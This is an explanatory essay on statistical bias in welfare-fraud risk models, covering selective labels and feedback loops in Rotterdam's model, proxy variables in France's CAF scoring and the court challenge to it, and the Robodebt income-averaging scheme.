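A benefit agency finds out whether a claim is correct only when someone checks it. A supervised model learns from the recorded outcomes of past cases, called labels, so it can learn only from people whom earlier investigators picked. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. If staff picked different kinds of claimants for different reasons, the model can learn those reasons as if they were differences in behaviour. Rotterdam trained its model on records like these. CAF trains on random audit samples, which fix this problem but not others.

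### Equal behaviour, unequal records

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that made small loans and had repayment records only for the loans its officers approved. The data therefore could not show whether a program was right to approve someone the officers had refused. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links this problem to earlier medical work, from 1983, on *verification bias*, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors give only selected patients the definitive examination.

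Suppose that 20% of movers and 20% of settled claimants break a reporting rule, and that an agency has investigated 1,000 of each. Tips led it to most of the movers, perhaps because people in shared homes have more neighbours and landlords to report them. It picked most of the settled claimants at random. Half of the tips about each group are correct.

| | Movers | Settled claimants |
|---|---|---|
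| Investigated after a tip | 800 | 200 |
| Breaches found (50%) | 400 | 100 |
| Investigated at random | 200 | 800 |
| Breaches found (20%) | 40 | 160 |
| Breaches among all investigated | 44% | 26% |

A model trained on these 2,000 cases would estimate an odds ratio of about 2.2 for moving, although movers break the rule no more often than anyone else. Every label in the table is correct. An analyst who knew how each investigation began could find the mistake by looking only at the random cases, where 20% of each group broke the rule.

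Uneven selection can also favour the group that staff distrust. If staff followed up even the weakest tips about movers, so that only 20% proved right, the movers' overall rate would be 20%, compared with 26% for settled claimants, and the model would treat moving as a sign of lower risk. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) finds that, for some prediction tasks, a model trained on cases selected with bias can favour the group that was discriminated against, provided the labels are accurate. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) finds in experiments that inaccurate labels hurt a disadvantaged group when they raise its recorded fraud rate and help it when they lower that rate.

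### Which cases Rotterdam learned from

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model that combined 315 variables in 500 decision trees. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. People in the top tenth of the list could be referred for investigation, and staff typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year.

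According to Gemeente Rotterdam's own project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the team labelled a past case a breach if the investigation had led the city to reclaim money or to end or adjust the benefit. The team rejected deliberate fraud as the model's target because the records did not always show intent, so the label also covers honest mistakes.

According to Gemeente Rotterdam, nearly all past investigations had followed a signal, such as a tip from a resident or a report of earnings. Between 50% and 60% of the investigated cases involved breaches, compared with 10% to 25% in earlier random samples. Lighthouse Reports gives similar figures for the 2020 and 2021 version, where about half the training cases were positive, compared with 21% in a random sample.

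A surplus of breaches is fairly harmless if it affects every kind of claimant equally, because all the scores are then too high but the ranking stays the same. For example, a score of 0.67 from a model trained on 50% breaches would mean a probability of about 35% in a population where the true rate is 21%. The ranking becomes inaccurate when the surplus differs between groups, as it does for the movers in the table.

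Rotterdam's investigations differed between groups, partly by housing. Besides random checks and tips, the city ran theme investigations, which covered everyone of a certain type. Its project report lists 3,957 investigations of men who lived alone, 2,401 of men who lived in a household with others and 1,013 of women who did. Investigators found a reason to end a benefit or reclaim money in 25% to 27% of these cases, hardly more than the 24% in a random sample of 771. The city included theme investigations in the training data, where half of all cases were breaches, so people investigated for their living arrangements could have looked less likely than average to have committed a breach. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the selection skewed the model but could not establish which groups it harmed.

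### Traces of earlier investigations

Investigations can change the records a model learns from. An early version of the model associated a place of residence outside Rotterdam, such as Breda or Suriname, with a much higher rate of unlawful benefits. The city would not have granted those benefits had it known the claimants lived elsewhere, so investigators had almost certainly discovered the real address and entered it in the file. The model was therefore "predicting" breaches from the results of investigations. The team fixed this by reconstructing each file as it stood before the investigation.

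The fix introduced a subtler problem. For people with several investigations, the team used the file from just before the first investigation that found a breach, so someone with one breach in three investigations counted as a breach. If each investigation had an independent 20% chance of finding a breach, someone investigated three times would have a 49% chance of a positive label, compared with 20% for someone investigated once. Groups that staff investigated repeatedly would look worse for that reason alone.

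In a 2017 pilot, staff investigated 151 people with high scores and 101 people chosen at random, without knowing who was in which group. They had investigated all the high scorers before, compared with 31% of the random group. For 88% of the high scorers, an earlier investigation had found nothing. The project team called the overlap striking. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong.

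*Cost-sharers*, whose benefit is lower because other adults live with them, made up 56% of the high scorers and 11% of all claimants, but only 2% of the cases the model had learned from. Dutch law introduced the category in 2015, so few older cases could include it. Investigations in 2015 also found breaches more often than investigations across all years (61% against 49%). The model may therefore have treated sharing a home as suspicious partly because it indicated that a case was recent.

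Breaches were more common among the high scorers than in the random group (40% against 31%), but a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the scores were unrelated to breaches. The city ended high scorers' benefits significantly more often (23% against 9%), but reclaimed money about equally often in both groups. High scorers were also more likely to have left benefits for work or study before anyone could investigate them. The team suspected that the model was partly predicting who would soon find a job.

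### Fifty-two young people

The training data for Rotterdam's 2020–21 model contained 12,707 cases, of which 52, or 0.4%, were claimants under 27. That age group made up 6.93% of the city's caseload, so a representative set would have included about 880 of them. Age was nevertheless the most important variable, with almost three times the influence of the next one. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, and younger people scored higher.

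Scores fell steadily with age over the whole range, so the pattern for young people did not rest only on the 52 in the sample. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the Pulitzer Center's copy of an article that WIRED produced with Lighthouse Reports, therefore goes a little too far in saying that the model drew its conclusion about young people from a sample too small to be useful. But the model had little basis for distinguishing a 22-year-old from people nearer 30, because a decision tree gives her the value of whichever age band she falls into, and most of the cases in the youngest bands must have been people nearer 30.

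### What the journalists tested

Lighthouse Reports obtained the trained model and ran two kinds of test. In the first, it compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as parents and non-parents. In the second, it made copies of the whole dataset, gave everyone in one copy a characteristic and everyone in another its opposite, and compared the results. The second test resembles an adjusted odds ratio because everything else about each person stays the same.

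The two tests can produce quite different results. Parents were over-represented in the top tenth by a factor of almost 1.7 in the first test, but giving everyone one child in the second raised the share in the top tenth by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from things that went with parenthood, such as a past relationship. In the first test, people in financial difficulty were more than twice as likely as others to be in the top tenth, but this figure also includes the effect of whatever else they had in common.

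For housing, the journalists scored copies in which everyone had lived at their address for 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 days. *rotterdam risk scores*, a working online reconstruction of the model, shows how the trees use such variables. One tree splits claimants by whether they have lived at their address for less than 4,550 days, about twelve and a half years, so someone who moved last week follows the same branch as someone who moved ten years ago. Other trees split claimants by whether they have more than seven registered addresses or any housemates. A single tree contributes very little to the score. One path through the 4,550-day split ends in a value of 0.0066, and the other 499 trees may treat the same variable differently.

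The journalists also combined characteristics into two invented people: Sara, a single mother with money problems, and Yusef, an Iraqi migrant who shares a flat. The Pulitzer Center starts from a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changes his file step by step. The riskiest rank is 30,000, and investigation becomes likely above 27,000.

| Change to the file | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
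| Typical man | | 16,815 |
| **Towards Sara:** woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |
| **Towards Yusef:** speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| Shares a flat in a mostly migrant district | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| Caseworker doubts he will find work | 3,290 | 28,746 |

The housing step is the largest in both profiles, though it changes housemates and district together. In a model built from trees, the size of each step also depends on the order of the changes. The ranks are approximate, because the journalists simulated the list of 30,000 scores from the average and spread the city gave them.

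Giving everyone in the dataset Sara's characteristics made them almost three times as likely to be flagged as giving them the opposite profile did. A migrant mother, who combined Sara's and Yusef's characteristics, was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

These tests show how the model scored people, but not whether the scores were accurate. The city withheld the outcomes of individual cases, so the journalists could not check whether parents or people with money problems had broken the rules more often. Some of the combinations of traits they invented may also be rare or impossible, such as a 60-year-old with a small child. The city rebuilt the model every year, so other versions may have behaved differently. In the 2017 pilot, women made up a smaller share of high scorers than of the caseload, whereas the version the journalists tested gave women higher scores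 than men.

The model's accuracy is also disputed. Rotterdam's evaluation found that the model performed 50% better than random selection, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". Even if the city's figure is right, data matching, a much simpler method, may have done better. The project report lists 139 investigations prompted by data matching, and 56% of them led the city to end a benefit or reclaim money.

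### The city's reply

Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It agreed that Dutch-language skills were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. It also defended the purpose of the checks, arguing that the longer a change in a claimant's circumstances goes unnoticed, the more unpleasant the result for the claimant.

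The model's code included a script to test whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth. The city confirmed that it never ran this script, although it did run similar tests. The script would have missed much of the link with deprivation anyway, because it did not cover financial difficulty, housemates or time at an address.

In 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned of biased results. Its report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") gave low literacy as an example of a proxy and found the safeguards inadequate. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods.

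The Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the official public entry for the model, says the city gave up on a replacement because it could not rule out bias linked to nationality or origin. The entry also says the algorithm did not process age or health status, which is hard to reconcile with the model's variables for age, addiction and the number of days with physical problems.

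### When a model trains on its own results

A *feedback loop* arises when a model's decisions determine the data the next version learns from. The best-known example is early predictive policing software, which used recorded crime to decide where to send patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance police recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If the software sends extra patrols to the first district, officers will record more offences there, and the next version will learn from data that seem to confirm that the first district has more crime.

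Lighthouse Reports (2024) quotes a Dutch data protection officer's warning about welfare fraud projects aimed at poor neighbourhoods: "We will find fraud here because we have looked". The government announced, after months of reporting, that it would stop all neighbourhood-based projects to detect benefit fraud.

The loop is weaker in a model that learns from the *share* of checks that find a breach, because a check that finds nothing weakens the pattern that prompted it. In the earlier example, movers had a recorded rate of 44% and settled claimants 26%. Suppose the agency now checks 1,000 more movers each year because of their scores, finds the true rate of 20% among them, and adds the results to its data. The movers' recorded rate falls to 32% after one year, 28% after two and 26% after three. It then matches the rate for settled claimants, so the false pattern has disappeared, but only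 after 3,000 checks based on it.

This correction depends on accurate labels, and several common practices undermine it. Rotterdam's rule that one breach outweighs any number of clean investigations would hide many of the clean results for people the city checked repeatedly. Investigators may also look harder at someone with a high score and find small errors they would miss in other files. And if the agency stops checking a group with low scores, it won't learn that it has underestimated the group's risk.

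*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines a more severe loop, in fraud systems whose operators never learn whether a flagged case was fraud. Later models train on every flagged case as if it were fraud. In the experiment, two groups started with almost equal false positive rates, and the unfairness then grew as new models trained on the old ones' mistakes. Benefit investigators usually check flagged cases, but the IRS can create a similar loop by recording unanswered letters as errors.

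Rotterdam fed the results of each year's investigations into the next version of its model, including results from investigations the model had prompted. It also continued random and theme checks, which would have added some evidence that didn't depend on the model's selections.

### What random audits can repair

CAF avoids both problems. It built its 2026 model from random audits and will not update it with the results of later checks. It also excluded information about earlier checks and disputes, so a past investigation cannot raise a score directly. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, examines whether the random sample is representative.

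In the example with movers, a random sample would give both groups a rate of about 20%, so the model would give moving no weight. Even a small random sample can fill the gaps that a large selective one leaves. A random sample of 1,000 Rotterdam claimants would include about 69 people under 27, more than the 52 in the city's training set of 12,707.

But those 1,000 claimants would yield only about 210 breaches, too few to learn reliable patterns from 315 variables. A city would need a much simpler model or many years of audits. Freezing a model also means it can become outdated. CAF built its previous version on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and replaced it only in January 2026, so for years the model did not reflect major reforms to in-work and housing benefits.

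An agency without random audits might give under-represented groups more weight. In Rotterdam, each of the 52 young people would have to count about 17 times, so one unusual case would stand in for about 17 claimants. Weighting also fails if investigators relied on something the file does not record, such as what a neighbour said. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often cannot solve the problem even when the file records everything relevant. If staff never investigate a certain kind of claimant, the agency has no such cases to weight.

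Versluis (2025), in *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, tried reweighting on artificial data modelled on Rotterdam's. Reweighting reduced the differences between profiles, but the data had no real fraud outcomes, so Versluis could not test whether the predictions became more accurate.

When some outcomes are unknown, newer methods calculate a range for the model's success rate. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people, of whom the agency has already investigated 300 and found 150 breaches. If none of the other 700 has broken a rule, the model's success rate is 15%, and if all of them have, it is 85%. D'Amour explains how a randomised trial comparing two ways of making decisions can narrow such a range, though not to a single figure. In this example, investigating a random 100 of the remaining 700 would narrow it much faster than such a trial.

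Random audits do not correct a badly chosen target. In the earlier example of equal fraud and unequal error, a model trained on a perfect random sample would still rank the unsettled group higher. The French model of 2018 also learned from random audits, so uneven selection cannot explain why files with a recent change of address had twice the odds of a large overpayment.

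## Why deleting the address does not delete the information

Deleting a variable that raises poor claimants' scores, such as recent address changes, removes only part of its effect, because other entries in the file contain some of the same information and take over part of its weight. In January 2026, France's CAF replaced its 2018 model with one that uses no address data. Lone parents make up about the same share of the highest-scoring claimants under the new model as under the old one, although the new model no longer has a category for them.

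### Where the weight goes

*Redundant encoding* means that several variables contain the same information, so a model can still use it after one of them is removed. In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 claimants have recently gone on and off a minimum-income benefit. Of these, 60% have also moved house, compared with 10% of the other 8,000. Among claimants with neither characteristic, 10% have a large overpayment. A move adds 10 percentage points to that rate, and an interrupted benefit adds 5.

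| | Claimants | True rate, and score with both variables | Score without address data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted benefit, moved | 1,200 | 25% | 21% |
| Interrupted benefit, did not move | 800 | 15% | 21% |
| Steady benefit, moved | 800 | 20% | 11% |
| Steady benefit, did not move | 7,200 | 10% | 11% |

Without address data, the model can only compare interrupted benefits with steady ones. It finds 420 overpayments among the 2,000 claimants with interrupted benefits (21%) and 880 among the other 8,000 (11%). The weight of an interrupted benefit has therefore doubled from 5 points to 10:

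new weight = own weight + deleted weight × difference in the share of movers = 5 + 10 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 10

This formula is exact for a model that adds up percentage points, but not for logistic regression, where the weight still tends to shift in the same way.

Suppose the agency has enough staff to check 2,000 claimants. With address data, it would check all the movers and nobody else. Without address data, it would check everyone with an interrupted benefit, and 1,200 of them would be movers. Movers would still face 60% of the checks while making up 20% of the caseload. The other 800 people checked have not moved. Their scores rose from 15% to 21% because people with similar benefit histories often move.

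Without the deleted variable, the agency finds 420 overpayments instead of 460. It would find about 260 if it picked claimants at random. The drop is small partly because the model recovers some of the deleted information from the remaining variables.

### CAF's rule for sensitive variables

CAF's designers began with seven characteristics that French discrimination law protects and that the agency's files can reveal: family situation, sex, nationality, place of residence, economic vulnerability, age and disability. They kept a variable related to one of these only if benefit rules could explain its link to overpayments.

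Sex failed the test because no benefit depends on it. Children's ages passed because some payments end at a certain birthday. Disability benefits also passed, but the designers later dropped them for adding too little to the predictions. Some benefits have different conditions for foreign claimants, which can lead to overpayments, but CAF removed nationality anyway because it is so sensitive. The designers also excluded what they call behavioural data, such as phone calls, logins and exchanges of documents.

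The old model had 41 variables. The new one consists of two shorter formulas, because CAF has since begun pre-filling income declarations. The first has 17 variables and covers the months before pre-filling began, and the second has 11 and covers the months after. A claimant's score weights each formula by the number of months it covers in the past two years, so the first formula will be out of use by March 2027.

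The rule removes characteristics that have nothing to do with entitlement, but it removes few signs of deprivation. Means-tested benefits depend on income, so designers can nearly always find a benefit rule that explains why a sign of low income is associated with overpayments.

Several of the remaining variables closely reflect claimants' economic situation:

| Characteristic | Files that met the target | Odds ratio before pre-filling | Odds ratio after pre-filling |
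|---|---|---|---|
| One change in entitlement to the minimum-income benefit in 24 months | 32% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Two or more such changes | 37% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 33% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 42% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 32% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 4% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The address history of the woman who moved twice would no longer raise her score. But suppose she also lost her job, claimed the minimum-income benefit for a few months and then found work. If CAF counts the start and end of the benefit as two changes, the newer formula multiplies her odds by 1.8. Her score would rise from 0.50 to 0.64, a slightly larger increase than the two moves caused in the original example.

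Unstable housing also remains in the model indirectly. CAF says retired claimants have lower odds (ratios of 0.8 and 0.6 in the two formulas) partly because their housing is stable. The model also still includes a student's confirmation that she is keeping her term-time home, with odds ratios of 1.8 and 1.2.

The two formulas may show weight moving from deleted variables to those that remain. The shorter one leaves out the amount of minimum-income benefit, the family supplement for larger households and what the children do. It gives more weight to some variables that overlap with these, including repeated changes in the minimum-income benefit, a child over 19 and high total benefits, as we would expect from the two-variable example. This doesn't prove that the deletions caused the shift, because CAF also designed the shorter formula to predict a different outcome, which ignores errors that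 pre-filling should prevent.

### Lone parents under the old and new models

The 2018 model had a category for lone parents and gave them 1.7 times the odds of otherwise similar couples with children. The new model has no such category. It puts 98% of lone parents in a broad group called "other situations", along with most single people and some couples with one earner, according to minutes from Cnaf, the national fund that heads the CAF network (*Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique*, 2025).

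Lone parents head 16% of claimant households, but they made up 43% of the highest-scoring 5% under the 2018 model. Under the new model, they make up 43% or 40% of that group, depending on which of its two formulas is used.

The weight of 1.7 has gone, but lone parents' position has barely changed, most likely because they often receive several income-dependent benefits, all of which still count. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deletion, though, because the new model also uses newer audits and reflects reforms to benefits. These figures don't show what happened to people who move often, because the statistics that campaigners have drawn from CAF's internal study don't cover them.

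Pre-filling probably explains more of the fall to 40% than the rule on sensitive variables does, since both formulas exclude address, sex and nationality. In an April press kit, Cnaf (2026) reports that claimants accepted 96% of pre-filled declarations without asking for changes.

The "other situations" group, which includes lone parents, has an odds ratio of 1 only because the designers chose it as the reference. The ratio therefore does not support CAF's argument, in its minutes, that the group carries no extra risk. Couples in which both partners work have a ratio of 0.8, so a lone parent has 1.25 times the odds of an otherwise similar working couple. Couples with an inactive partner have a higher ratio than lone parents, at 1.3. The model therefore treats lone parents differently from some couples, although it does not single them out.

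### Accurate scores can still concentrate checks

Lone parents do have large overpayments more often. In the random audits, 31% of their files met the target, compared with 18% of all files. They make up 16% of households and 27% of the overpayments CAF wants to find, but 43% of the top scores.

Ranking can cause that second gap even when every score is correct. In the invented caseload below, each household has a true risk of 10%, 30% or 60%, and the model's score equals that risk. The number of lone parents and their overall overpayment rate match CAF's figures.

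| True risk and score | Lone parents | Other households | Lone parents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 6,720 | 6% |
| 30% | 880 | 1,260 | 41% |
| 60% | 320 | 420 | 43% |
| All households | 1,600 | 8,400 | 16% |
| Expected overpayments | 496 | 1,302 | 28% |

If the agency checks only the 740 households with a score of 60%, lone parents receive 43% of the checks. They have 28% of the overpayments, but many of those are in households with a score of 30%, which the agency doesn't check. A cutoff turns a moderate difference in risk into a much larger difference in checks, similar to a high threshold in anomaly detection.

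The burden is even less equal among people without an overpayment. The agency checks 128 of the 1,104 lone parents (11.6%) and 168 of the 7,098 others (2.4%). A lone parent without an overpayment is therefore almost five times as likely to be checked, although the model has made no error about either group.

The share of lone parents rises towards the top of CAF's real list. They made up 49% of the highest-scoring 1% under the 2018 model, and offices checked nearly all of that 1%. Cnaf expects lone parents to make up about half of those checked if it checks 1% of households, and 40% to 43% if it checks 5%. It therefore presents more checks as a way to spread their effects.

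The share would fall, but far more lone parents would face a check. One per cent of 13.8 million households is 138,000, and half of those, 69,000, are lone parents. Five per cent is 690,000, of which roughly 280,000 to 300,000 would be lone parents. A lone parent's chance of a check would rise from about 3% to about 13%.

A *weighted lottery* could reduce the concentration of checks on lone parents without adding more checks. If the agency drew households at random but gave one with a 60% score six times the chance of one with a 10% score, lone parents would face 28% of the checks, in line with their share of overpayments. The lottery would give up much of the model's advantage, because about 29% of checks would find an overpayment, compared with 60% when the agency checks the highest scores first and 18% when it ignores the scores.

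### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CAF's refusal to withdraw the model. Ten more have since joined them. They accuse CAF of direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. They also accuse it of indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are necessary and appropriate.

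The claim of direct discrimination concerns the model's variables. La Quadrature du Net lists those that raise scores, including the minimum-income benefit, an inactive partner and repeated changes in entitlement, and links each to family situation or economic vulnerability. CAF replies that it needs this information to calculate what people are owed. The organisations answer that using family circumstances to choose whom to investigate causes harm, even though using them to calculate a benefit does not.

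The distinction is good, but the organisations' statistical test for direct discrimination is weak. They treat a protected characteristic as a disadvantage if its odds ratio is above 1. CAF could make every ratio 1 or lower, without changing the ranking, by choosing the riskiest category of each variable as the reference. A sounder test would compare the scores of two people who differ only in the protected characteristic.

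The evidence for indirect discrimination is about who gets checked. *Mémoire en réplique*, the reply Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh wrote as the organisations' lawyer in December 2025, quotes an internal CAF study of the 2018 model. Recipients of the minimum-income benefit were 13% of claimants but 51% of those staff checked because of the model in 2024. Households of one foreign national were 8% of claimants but 23% of those checked.

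La Quadrature du Net says the study also finds households with non-EU nationals over-represented among the new model's high scores, although that model has no nationality variable. The cause could be redundant encoding, a real difference in overpayment rates, or both. To find out, CAF would have to compare random audit results for households with and without non-EU nationals, as it has done for lone parents. Its ethics working group has asked for similar work on nationality and disability.

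CAF disputes that the study is reliable or significant. The organisations point out that it covers all claimants in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the gaps. CAF mainly argues that any search for errors in means-tested benefits will inherently target people on low incomes. The organisations reply that a design that targets them is what makes the model discriminatory. They also argue that the state cannot make benefits for poor people complicated and then use the resulting mistakes to justify extra checks.

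CAF's defence explains why some concentration on low-income households is hard to avoid, but doesn't establish that the current level is necessary. A weighted lottery would also select these households disproportionately, though to a lesser degree, and the court could ask what CAF would lose by using one.

Another dispute is over automated decisions. European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision. CAF notes that, within a year, staff had not checked 37% of people with scores of at least 0.9. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replies that the chance of a check rose with the score, from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% for the highest. Staff clearly use some discretion, but the score still strongly influences whom they check.

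France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, sent the court an opinion in October 2025. The ombudsman wrote that CAF had not provided enough information to establish that the extra checks on protected groups are necessary and appropriate, and had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a press release from a European anti-racism network that joined the case, says the ombudsman "confirmed" serious discrimination, which is a stronger claim than the quoted opinion makes. The organisations also cite the opinion to support their claim that no legitimate aim exists, but it calls sound management of public money and the fight against fraud legitimate aims.

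CAF could still lose simply by failing to prove that it did not discriminate. Under French law, once claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to justify the practice. CAF disputes that this rule applies here, and the organisations want the EU court to settle the question if necessary. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), the ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, renewed its criticism, calling the justification for the unequal treatment "approximative" (imprecise) and the evaluation of its effects on claimants deficient.

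ENAR expected a public hearing in spring 2026. No ruling appears to have been published as of early December. A referral to the EU court, which the organisations also want, would delay the outcome further.

Judging by the figures for lone parents, deleting variables might answer the claim of direct discrimination but barely reduce indirect discrimination. One way to reduce the remaining indirect discrimination requires the designers to put the sensitive variable back.

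### Keeping the variable to neutralise it

In *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed including the sensitive variable when training the model, so that it receives its own weight and the other variables do not absorb its effect. When designers use the model to score people, they give everyone the same value for that variable, usually the average.

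In the two-variable example, a model trained on both variables adds 10 points for a move and 5 for an interrupted benefit. Since 20% of claimants have moved, the agency instead adds the average of 2 points to everyone's score, whether or not they have moved. Claimants with interrupted benefits then score 17% and the rest 12%.

| Method | Weight of interrupted benefit | Average score, movers | Average score, others |
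|---|---|---|---|
| Use both variables | 5 points | 23% | 10.5% |
| Delete the move | 10 points | 17% | 12% |
| Include the move, then hold it constant | 5 points | 15% | 12.5% |

Neutralising reduces the gap that deletion leaves from 5 points to 2.5. The remaining gap exists because people who move have their benefits interrupted more often, and in this example interruptions raise the risk of overpayment even for people who don't move. The method does not guarantee equal scores or equal numbers of checks.

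The choice between deletion and neutralising can also change who comes first in the ranking. Suppose self-employment adds 7 points and is unrelated to moving or interrupted benefits. After deletion, an interrupted benefit adds 10 points, so the agency checks claimants with interrupted benefits before the self-employed. After neutralising, it adds 5 points, so the agency checks the self-employed first.

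The method works best when the file records the sensitive variable and includes enough people with each combination of characteristics. If nearly everyone with an interrupted benefit had moved, the program would have too few cases to estimate the two weights separately. The method also works best when a move adds about the same risk for everyone. In a model with 500 decision trees, a move may matter only for certain claimants, so giving everyone the average would be less straightforward. Designers could instead score each person once as a mover and once as a non-mover, then average the two scores.

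Neutralising can also remove some errors introduced by past investigations. In the earlier example, tips led staff to more movers who had broken a rule, so a model wrongly learned that moving was risky. If the model includes the move as a variable, much of that false risk is assigned to the move, and the agency removes that part by holding the variable constant. The method would not help if the tips had been about people with interrupted benefits, because the model would still use that variable.

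CAF could easily try holding address changes constant, since it has their dates. Deprivation is harder to hold constant because no single entry records it. Low income is a sign of deprivation, but it is also part of the benefit calculation, so holding it constant would discard information about how an entitlement can go wrong.

Agencies have reasons to resist this method. It deliberately makes the scores less accurate, because a model predicts better from the remaining data when other variables can absorb the deleted variable's weight. Including a protected characteristic can also look like discrimination, even if it never affects anyone's score. CAF removed nationality at the outset, and under the organisations' test in court, a published odds ratio above 1 for foreign claimants would look like an admission. The agency would have to explain that it measured the effect of nationality in order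 to remove it.

CAF already separates training data from scoring data for one of the 2026 model's weights. It used employers' income data to calculate that weight and leaves those data out when it scores claimants. Holding nationality or address constant would need a similar separation.

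## How a flag becomes a debt or a loss of benefits

A flag costs a claimant money only if the agency acts on it. Whether she can correct a mistake depends on the agency's rules about letters, evidence, appeals and recovery, which tend to work worst for people who move often and have little money. Such rules caused most of the harm in four scandals that inquiries and courts have examined. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and South Africa used fixed rules rather than a trained model. The Dutch tax authority used a trained model, but most of the financial harm came from its policy of reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall.

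### From a letter to a debt

Suppose that in September the agency writes to the woman in the invented example who moved twice, asking for a year of bank statements. It takes her address from a list it drew up in July, so the letter goes to her sister's flat and nobody forwards it. In October the agency suspends her housing support. In December it decides she has failed to prove her entitlement and demands the year's payments back, although all of them were correct. She may first hear of this when her landlord asks about the rent, and by then the appeal deadline is close.

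The *burden of proof* determines who loses when evidence is missing. An unanswered letter can end a claim or create a debt if the claimant bears the burden, but leaves the claim as it was if the agency does.

Agencies have a reasonable case for putting the burden of proof on people who apply for a benefit. The applicant has her own tenancy agreement and bank statements, and the agency can't easily find out about cash work or who lives in a flat. The case is weaker when the agency tries to recover money it paid years ago. The recipient may have had no reason to keep her payslips, while the agency may have the power to get the same information from her employer.

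Small disadvantages at each step add up to a large one. In the invented figures below, an agency flags 1,000 settled and 1,000 unsettled claimants, all of whom it has paid correctly.

| | Settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Never see the letter | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| See it but lack the papers | 90 (10% of the rest) | 210 (30% of the rest) |
| Wrongly told to repay | 190 | 510 |
| Win an appeal | 95 (half) | 102 (one in five) |
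| Left with a false debt | 95 | 408 |

The unsettled group ends up with more than four times as many false debts, although the agency flagged both groups equally. If its model also flagged twice as many unsettled people, the group would have more than eight times as many. An adviser helps most with the appeal, because the claimant has to know that she can appeal, meet the deadline and understand which rule the agency got wrong.

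### Robodebt: a year's income spread evenly

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The government compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to Centrelink, the national benefits service, with their yearly earnings in tax office records. If a person supplied no evidence of their fortnightly earnings, the government could divide the yearly figure evenly across the year and treat any gap as unreported income.

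Suppose a man earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings during that time. He earns A$19,500 for the year, an average of A$750 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The table uses a simplified benefit of A$550 that falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150.

| Per fortnight | In work | On benefits |
|---|---|---|
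| Actual earnings | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$750 | A$750 |
| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$250 |
| False overpayment | none | A$300 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$3,900. Averaging has moved half of his wages into months when he had none.

Averaging would give the right result for someone who earned exactly A$750 every fortnight, so the mistakes fell on people with irregular work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the royal commission into the scheme, points out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially unlikely to have steady earnings across a tax year, because it doesn't coincide with the academic year. In 2017 he had warned about averaging, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken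 robodebt debts*.

Once the department had raised a debt, the recipient had to disprove it. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people trying to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand these documents itself. For some periods, the department's letters gave no phone number. Many people did not know they had a debt because they had moved, or because they no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to check their online inbox. Staff were supposed to exempt or help some vulnerable people, but the markers identifying them in the files often lapsed.

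Some people won their appeals, but the scheme continued. Schneider, who works for an association of Australian welfare-rights services, notes that the department kept using income averaging even as a tribunal rejected it in numerous cases. A successful appeal removed only that person's debt, so someone with an identical debt who did not appeal still had to pay. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-stage decisions, which would help advisers recognise a faulty rule.

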